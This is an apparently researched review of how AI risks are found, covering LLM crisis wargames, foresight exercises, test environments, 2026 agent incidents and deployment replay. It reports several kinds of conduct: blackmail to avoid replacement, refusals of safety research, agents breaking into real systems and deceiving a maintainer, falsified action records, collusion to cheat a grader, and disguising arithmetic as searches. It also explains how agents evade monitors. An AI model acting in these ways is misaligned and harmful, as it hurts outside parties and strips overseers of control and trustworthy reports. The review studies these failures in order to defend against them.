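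In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as military or foreign policy decision-makers in a simulated world of eight nations. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that these decisions followed no predictable pattern. A small number of runs could therefore have missed them and made a model look safe.

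### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

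On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew when this had been an accident.

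The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions that the accident rule turned into all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

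Reid Pauly found that human players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 Cold War games, which makes these figures look alarming. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people. But the scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually meant losing territory. In one scenario, the rising power was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Human players repeatedly dropped hydrogen bombs in the RAND mathematicians' game, which also had fixed rules for the effects of an attack. To learn whether the models are more reckless than people, researchers would need to have people play the same game.

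The tournament is better evidence about how the models differ, because all three played under the same rules. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. But GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. On a scale where all-out war is 1,000, the median of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

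Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it restrained. Any model that advises officials could plausibly fail in the same way, by appearing restrained until it faces a deadline. An easy possible remedy is to run each safety test both with and without a deadline. This would also isolate the effect of deadlines better than the tournament did. The tournament's scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines, so the stories may explain some of the change in the model's behavior.

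None of this depends on the models being good stand-ins for presidents, and the tournament gives little reason to think they are. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which has models play out a dispute over Greenland, explains that such a simulation recovers patterns in the training data about how leaders are expected to behave, not their real psychology. As Payne observes, that data includes a large Cold War literature that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. A model that uses them may be following that literature more closely than any leader has.

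### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with language models, which the nuclear tournament did not do. The researchers had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a confrontation between the United States and China, and ran the same game with three now-obsolete OpenAI models. Players advised the US President about an American carrier group facing a swarm of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed some of the militia, and players chose a response. Players had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

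Experts and models reacted similarly to most changes in the scenario. Both changed their choices in response to China's behaviour but not to the weapon's accuracy. They differed more on individual actions.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | Chance of aggression in move two after restraint in move one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
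| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The first column of figures counts actions for which Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, so they may have missed some real differences. Even so, the two more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so greater capability did not make the models more like people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and later to increase defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

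The models' discussions were a poorer match. One model wrote the lines for all six members of a team, and the members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". When they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. This uniformity is a serious defect in a search for overlooked threats, which often depends on one person who is willing to disagree. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, only one group questioned the reliance on telecommunications.

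Hogan and Brennen point out that character did matter in Snow Globe. Their doves and hawks had explicit goals, and each leader answered a separate prompt, whereas the pacifists and sociopaths had only a temperament, and a single model wrote for the whole team. Either difference, or the choice of model, could explain the conflicting results. A designer who wants disagreement should probably give each player its own prompt and explicit goals.

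*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) later compared six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of American graduate students in four exercises, three about geopolitical crises and one about a wildfire. Players chose economic, security and political actions from menus of three to six options. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random picking from such menus would give.

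The fall may come from the procedure. The students discussed the results of round one before they chose again, whereas the published prompt has the model write every country's choices for both rounds at once. The model therefore can't react to the results of round one or to unexpected choices by other players. This makes the first round the fairer comparison, although it involves students and not officials. Agreement on average can mislead in any case. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which studies repeated rock-paper-scissors, warns that models can show the same overall trends as people without being reliable proxies for them.

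### Simulated participants in a foresight exercise

To help find threats, a model may only need to suggest consequences that somebody can then check, not predict a leader's decision. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tried this with the Futures Wheel method. Participants list a new technology's immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society as a whole.

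The researchers chose four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that teaches children science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini each received a one-word attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and worked through the wheel without seeing one another's answers. Each copy then sorted its results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran this 30 times for each use. Depending on the use, a run produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, which yielded 27 to 47 distinct risks.

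For comparison, 84 people, half experts and half laypeople, individually filled in the same kind of wheel, and 36 of the 84 could ask an AI for suggestions. A panel of 170 experts then rated the risks the models had come up with from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether each risk was plausible, useful for policy and "novel – not heard before". A separate panel of 120 experts rated the risks the people had come up with. Neither panel knew where the risks had come from.

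The models' risks had average novelty scores ranging from 2.64 for the chatbot to 2.99 for the griefbot. These are below the neutral point of 3, so raters leaned slightly towards having heard of the risks already. The risks people proposed mostly scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality, but raters thought them more likely and more severe. Some of the gap may come from using different panels, and a rater's surprise is weak evidence that a threat is new. Fröhling and colleagues say that the models' risks are rearrangements of what people have already anticipated, not true "unknown unknowns".

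Seven senior specialists also reviewed the risks the models had identified for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app. They judged most to be real risks to society, and one admitted they had never thought about a few of them in that way. They set others aside as too vague or too general, such as data breaches, which can happen with any AI product. They added 19 risks that the models had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it.

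That question is much closer to a threat model than most of the models' output. A typical entry on the models' list for the toy predicts that poor social skills will become widespread among children and lead to isolation, without explaining how. The specialist's version identifies the child, the device and the missing step. It also suggests a remedy, since a manufacturer could arrange before the toy goes on sale who receives such a disclosure and how quickly they must act. But the specialists had already seen the models' list, and might not have thought of these additions without it.

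### A thousand runs are not a thousand minds

A model's answers vary between runs, even though every run draws on the same training. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the decision. Unlike the differences between a diplomat and an engineer, these differences don't come from having learned different things.

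A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can cost. Suppose that researchers want to know how often an outcome occurs across all the models that might plausibly play a role. Let *n* be the number of runs and ρ the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from which model is playing. If all the runs use one model, they are worth only this many independent runs:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

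With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, a thousand runs of one model are equivalent to about 10 independent runs, and adding more runs can't raise that number above 10. Two hundred runs of each of five models would be equivalent to about 48 independent runs, if the models are independent of one another.

Fröhling and colleagues found a similar limit. The number of distinct risks grew with each run at first but levelled off after about 20 runs, and the mix of topics was nearly the same from run to run. Repetition is therefore a good way to exhaust the risks one model will generate from a prompt. Researchers can stop when the number levels off, but they may still not have found most of the risks.

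#### Mixing models

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* proposes using several different models, just as a diplomatic team benefits from members with different views. The nuclear tournament supports this, since with only GPT-5.2 it would have been a single game in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, while with only Claude it would have suggested that such crises become nuclear within a few turns.

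Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text. Solopova and colleagues found that their six models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students. All six gave justifications based mostly on stability and cooperation, and rarely on power or hostility, so a mixed team might still lack a convincing aggressor. Fröhling and colleagues tried two other models, one from a different company, and all three produced almost no environmental consequences, while the human specialists quickly thought of the electronic waste from discarded toys.

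#### Varying the roles

Assigning attitudes to the models widened the range of answers in the foresight study. In a pilot without them, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks. With them, pessimistic models still produced mostly risks, while optimistic ones added benefits. The attitudes mainly changed whether the models listed benefits or risks, which helps with balance but less with finding a threat that no version of the model would mention. Fröhling and colleagues suggest roles based on occupation and experience, such as a caregiver or an engineer. A model can only play a caregiver from what people have written about caregiving, so this should work best for dangers that caregivers have already described.

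#### Adding people

Human review has the best evidence, since the seven specialists removed weak risks and supplied better ones. Experts who could ask an AI for suggestions listed 23 to 32 risks for each use, compared with 7 to 17 for experts without one, though these were different people. However, Fröhling and colleagues worry that easy suggestions will narrow human brainstorming. A team could guard against this by having reviewers write down their own risks before they see the models' list.

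People can also join the game itself, and Snow Globe lets them take over any role, including the control. A human opponent would bring knowledge and motives that the models don't share, but would make each run slow again. One compromise is to run a scenario hundreds of times with models alone, pick out the few strangest games, and have specialists replay those from the turn where they diverged from the rest.

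Researchers could use AI incidents that happened after the models' training ended to test whether any of these mixtures finds real threats. They would give models, people and mixed teams the same description of the situation before the incidents and the same amount of time to work. Judges would then count how many of the incidents each group had described. The models would need to run without internet access, and the people would have to be unfamiliar with the incidents, which may be harder to ensure.

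## AI agents observed in constructed environments

In a constructed environment, a language model acts as itself instead of guessing what someone else, such as a minister, would do. If the environment gives the model a chance to misbehave, observing it is the most direct way to learn how current AI systems go wrong.

Researchers can build a test environment around a failure they already suspect, or have a model improvise many environments and observe how the agents behave. In the summer of 2026, agents in several test environments reached real computer systems and did things their testers had not planned to look for.

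### Scenarios built around a suspicion

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would turn against their employers. The researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in invented companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Each model had a harmless business goal. The researchers then either threatened to replace the model or changed the company's direction to conflict with that goal.

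Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes an earlier scenario of this kind from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4. In that scenario, the model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer.

The researchers had supplied the threat, the secret and the means of using it, so the model only had to decide to combine them. Models from every developer tested chose some form of malicious behaviour in at least some cases when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goal, so the failure is not limited to one company's training. But few real inboxes contain a secret so useful for blackmail, and the scenario leaves out the honest ways of objecting that real workplaces usually offer. Researchers could add a manager who is willing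 to hear the model's objections and count how many models still resort to blackmail. If the number fell sharply, giving agents somebody to complain to would be an easy remedy to try.

#### Four hundred cases from documented failures

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures that other researchers had documented, such as scheming, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, and extends them to related situations in which agents might work. Each of its 20 scenarios combines a misaligned motive, a harmful capability and a way of evading monitoring. In one, an agent that is short of memory shares a computer with other programs, and it can shut down a competitor's program and pass this off as routine maintenance. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, which makes 400 cases.

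The researchers specified in advance which actions would count as dangerous. A case is a failure only if the agent completes the dangerous action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, does not detect it. A case where the agent misbehaves and is caught counts as a success for control, so the failure rate understates how often agents misbehave.

Huang and colleagues also gave 13 models a separate set of 29 shorter tests, to see whether these would predict the failures. They averaged the results into scores from 0 to 1 for motive (*M*), capability (*C*) and evasion (*E*), and multiplied the three:

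Loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

A model with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 would get their product, 0.12. A zero on any factor would make the product zero, because on this view a model needs all three to escape control. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 and correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score explains about a third of the variation in failures across models and scenarios.

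Some of the agreement between the short tests and the long scenarios comes from their design. Several of the short tests measure whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing, which is also part of how the long scenarios define failure. In some scenarios, the operator also comes close to ordering the misconduct. In one published example, the operator tells a security agent to keep a hidden copy of a dangerous program, and the agent does so. An agent that obeys a malicious operator is dangerous, but it has not developed a hidden aim of its own.

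Huang and colleagues then used Qwen3.5-27B to test remedies, running the same 400 cases with and without them. They averaged the results over three runs. RAND's crisis exercises still lack a comparison with and without remedies.

| Remedy | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion this model is best at | 30% |
| Training the model against its three worst motives | 25% |
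| Both | 22% |

Training against all five motives also brought the rate down to 25%, but it did more damage to the model's general abilities.

Warning the monitor may have increased failures in some scenarios while reducing them in others. Failures fell from 48% to 37% in scenarios about competing with other agents, and from 22% to 17% in scenarios about cooperating with them. But the overall rate across the four groups of 100 scenarios fell by only two points, so the rates in the other two groups must have risen by a combined eight points or so. This could be chance. It would also be expected if a monitor told what to look for attends less to everything else, much as people who saw a pruned fault tree forgot the missing branches.

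### Letting a model invent the scenarios

A scenario derived from documented failures is unlikely to stray far from them. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches more widely by leaving most of the invention to a model. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in ordinary language what to explore.
2. A model called the auditor turns the instruction into a situation and plays everyone and everything in it, including the users and the tools.
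3. The model under test, called the target, replies and uses the simulated tools. The auditor makes up the results and continues the conversation over many turns.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour and summarises it.

Suppose the seed instruction is to test whether the target would hide a mistake from its employer. The auditor might invent a small charity and ask the target to reconcile its accounts. When the target opens the ledger, the auditor writes one showing that the target earlier paid the wrong person. If the target confesses at once, the auditor can give it more reason to hide the mistake, for example by having the charity's director mention that another error would end the project. Researchers don't have to build the environment themselves, so testing an idea takes them minutes of work.

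The launch post, *Petri*, reports a trial with 14 models and 111 seed instructions. During the audits, models deceived, tried to undermine oversight, cooperated with human misuse, and engaged in whistleblowing. Researchers already knew about all these kinds of behaviour, and the seed instructions had pointed the auditor towards risky behaviour. The auditor's contribution is to show the circumstances in which they occur. These matter most for whistleblowing, since reporting an employer may be right or disastrous depending on whether the model has understood the situation.

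Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide a clearer example of an unplanned result. AISI was looking for agents that sabotage AI research by secretly doing the work badly, and according to Anthropic it made Petri a major part of these tests. The tests found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but two Claude models often openly refused to help with safety research, citing concerns about its direction or about taking part in their own training. Such refusals could slow safety work at a laboratory that relied on the model, even without sabotage.

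Petri shares a weakness with wargames in which models play every role. If the auditor would never generate a test for a particular failure, that failure may not appear however many conversations it runs. If the failure did appear by accident, a judge set up to detect familiar kinds of misconduct could give it a low score. The third version of Petri separates the auditor from the target so that users can adapt each one separately, which should make it easier to try different kinds of auditor. It also includes an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product, because models often detect artificial details and infer that they are being tested. Users can now combine Petri with another tool, Bloom, to examine a chosen behaviour in more depth.

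Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool's results will seem more independent. Anthropic had used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but its pre-release audits did not show how seriously its models would misbehave in the incidents of 2026.

### Failures that need more than one agent

Most constructed environments contain one agent under test. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical disaster that such tests would miss, in which every agent does what its owner wanted. In July 2028, a bug disables a major internet provider, and its customers' AI agents move their work to other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack and shut new customers out. Firms switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power companies impose blackouts.

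Testing the agents separately would miss a failure that occurs only when many of them make the same decision at once. Suppose three cloud companies can each handle 100 units of work and each is handling 70. If one fails and its customers' agents divide its 70 units equally between the other two, each of those now has 105 and is overloaded. A test of one customer's agent would show it moving a single unit to a company with plenty of room, which is the correct decision.

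A simulated economy could reveal such a failure if it had enough agents competing for something scarce. Even a small commercial simulation can show misconduct that depends on others. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A questionnaire about ethics would have given the wrong impression, because it would not have included another party to fix prices with.

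The essay recommends that AI companies test different models together and publish the results, but warns that the companies may be reluctant to share the necessary data. Such simulations would be best at showing which arrangements are fragile, for instance how much spare capacity the cloud companies need. They would be much weaker evidence of how often a cascade will occur, because the designers choose how many agents react alike.

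### Twelve hundred agents that should have been alone

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally ran an experiment with many agents. It had set tens of thousands of them to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Each agent was meant to work in isolation.

Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts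 AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers.

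OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. They spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that grader worked. Neither the agents nor their testers knew what the other was doing, so they misunderstood each other, as the separate teams in Schelling's games do.

Several of the behaviours could only occur in a group. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments to help the rest of the group, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chances of passing. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. A test of a single agent might have revealed that it wanted to cheat, but not that it would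 make sacrifices to help others cheat.

The agents also falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though these all appear to have been small trials. The investigators needed AI help to read so much material, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Wijk and colleagues are therefore less sure of this account than they would be of a simpler incident.

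The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The case is therefore limited as evidence about products, but it is still relevant to the danger of testing prototypes.

### Agents that explained reality away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. In its first account, published in July, Anthropic said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. But in September it concluded that they had disregarded or misread strong evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly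 pursued their task.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that check new packages, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation. When the library's registration page showed signs of being real, the model reasoned that uploading there would be wrong if the page were real, but concluded that it probably wasn't.

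Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while carrying out a plan that depended on ignoring it.

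#### Changing the evidence and running it again

Anthropic replayed parts of the incident to find out what would have stopped the model. Researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen moment, changed something in it, and let the model continue many times. Everything before the change stayed the same, so a difference in behaviour most likely came from the change.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act against systems outside the test stayed at about 45%. It stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that it was connected to a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

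Reminders about the limits of the task worked only briefly. The table shows how often the model stopped after a message telling it to leave other systems alone.

| Steps the model had taken since the reminder | Share of replays in which it stopped |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

An operator could have software repeat the reminder before every action. The replays make this a promising intervention, but they do not show whether a model would start to ignore the reminder after seeing it many times.

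The other models failed in different ways, so one remedy won't cover all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped as soon as it accepted that the systems were real, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays.

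Replays have their own weaknesses. Another Claude model made up the results of the agent's later actions. The agent was also continuing a transcript that contained its earlier misconduct, and a model that starts afresh might behave better.

Anthropic also rebuilt the incident as a simulation and ran it from the start. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took similarly harmful actions in about 30%. The successors did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

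### An attack on a real maintainer

In AISI's incident, by contrast, the testers had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

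The runs were not independent, which makes the apparently large difference between the two models harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. One agent's misbehavior can therefore raise the count of misbehavior in later runs.

It was unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was a real person. AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test, and said its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why the model pursued the attack.

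Researchers can test how much an agent's beliefs mattered by replaying an incident with one fact changed. If the model attacks just as often after they tell it that the maintainer is a real person with no part in the exercise, ignorance does not explain the attack. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it believed was real, which is evidence against the idea that the models would have behaved well if they had known their targets were real.

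### What people had predicted

None of these behaviours was unknown to everyone beforehand. The tests had missed particular circumstances, or a particular degree of severity.

| Behaviour in 2026 | What people had already described | What they had missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated agents cooperate to cheat (OpenAI) | A 2025 survey by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which covers agents that collude and deceive their human handlers | The scale, and agents' readiness to fail their own task for the group |
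| A model explains away signs that it is doing real harm (Anthropic) | Milder cases in Anthropic's own reports on earlier models | A test with mixed signals of reality and no permitted solution |
| An agent deceives real people to finish a task (AISI) | Theoretical work on deception as a means to a goal | That agents would use internet access against people |

Experts can know that a danger exists and still be wrong about its details. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, lists five mistaken expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Before the investigation, Cotra thought that a few agents had escaped separately to steal the answers. Cotra had not expected large-scale messaging, agents that took risks for one another, or serious attempts to falsify records. Details like these determine whether a safeguard works. For example, a company that expected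 only theft would restrict access to the answers, but this would not have helped because the agents already had them.

The behaviour was also visible before the attack. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and in early July it wiped one such board while dealing with a security problem. OpenAI overlooked at least part of the threat in its own records, and might have found it sooner by reading more transcripts than by building new scenarios.

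Much of the earlier research had also concentrated on motives other than completing the assigned task. The blackmail scenario gives the model a reason to avoid being replaced, and Huang and colleagues' five motives are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and seeking approval. In all three organisations' incidents, the agents were mostly trying to complete or pass the task they had been given. Huang and colleagues' definition of power-seeking partly covers this, since it includes gaining power to achieve an assigned goal. But an agent that is only trying to pass has no separate aim for a test to detect.

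The incidents suggest a threat model that combines three ordinary conditions: the agent cannot complete its task as instructed, it does not give up, and it has a way out of the environment. The first condition is not always necessary, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic has now added a test with a faulty task and no permitted solution. In the notation used earlier, this is a situation *s* that was missing from the list until it was found by accident, and researchers can now measure P(*F* | *s*) for each new model.

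One possible remedy is to let agents give up on a task. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Researchers could run the faulty test with and without a working way to abandon it, and compare how many agents leave the environment. This would cost little. Agents doing ordinary jobs also encounter impossible tasks.

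### When the test is the danger

Running a test many times makes it more likely to reveal a rare failure. It also makes it more likely that the failure will happen, which matters if the test can affect anything outside itself. Suppose that a company runs 20,000 agents and that 35% of them, or 7,000, have impossible tasks. If just one in a thousand of those would set up a secret channel, the chance that at least one does so is

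1 − (1 − 0.001)⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

At OpenAI, one agent's idea reached more than a thousand agents because other agents could read the messages. In a sealed environment, it would have produced only a few strange transcripts. Isolating runs from each other is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to keep them statistically independent, and researchers should check that isolation before a large experiment.

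Testers had also removed protections on purpose. They commonly switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in released products so that they can measure the most a model can do. AISI acknowledges that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the incident only after the agents had acted. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment good science but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

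AISI now plans to require a reason for any internet access, watch tests as they run, and check that every task has a permitted solution. These measures are sensible, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitors can also repeat an agent's mistakes. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

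Tighter containment makes a test less realistic, and a model that notices this may behave differently than it would in real use. Testers could restore some realism by building detailed copies of outside services, but better copies give an agent more reason to think that a real service is also a copy. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for an elaborate simulation. Anthropic found no single cause for this reasoning, but a model that is often told its targets are imaginary could plausibly learn to assume that they are. Testers could avoid the problem by listing the systems an agent may access and forbidding all others, real or simulated.

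## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer with millions of users can draw realistic situations for a new model from past conversations instead of inventing them. OpenAI's deployment simulation, announced in June 2026, has the unreleased model continue its users' past conversations.

Replaying real conversations can reveal failures that nobody suspected, because those conversations include whatever users happened to bring up, rather than just the temptation that a scenario's designer thought of.

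### The five steps

Williams and colleagues call the unreleased model X and the model already in use Y.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
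4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, they run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare.

Let *c* be a kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The predicted rate, *r*_c(X→Y), is the share of replies that show *c* when model X continues conversations that users had with model Y. The realised rate, *r*_c(X), is the share of replies that show *c* once people are using X. If X lies about tools in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations and then in 30 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers divide the larger rate by the smaller, so predicting 30 and then observing 20 gives the same error.

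The forecast is good only if people use X much as they used Y and the replay runs X as the real product would. The replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react or where the conversation would go next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

They used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All of these users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main study left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. It therefore provides little evidence about failures that arise mainly in those settings.

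### The one new failure it found

In a new behavior that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. For example, it might multiply a monthly price by 12 in the browser and present this as a lookup. The harm is usually small, but a user may trust a number more if it seems to come from a source.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, and their automated audit found the habit. An audit before release would therefore have caught it. GPT-5 had not shown the habit in the original conversations, so replaying old conversations can reveal new behaviour.

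This is only one failure, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. It was also easy to find. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. An audit that finds the most common failure may still miss one that is a hundred times rarer or looks more like normal work.

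The researchers also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To estimate how common a missed kind could be, they assumed that the audit always detects any kind that appears at least ten times. A kind of failure that occurs in 1 of every 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such kinds of failure, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The assumption about detection is the weak point, because calculator hacking is the only evidence for it.

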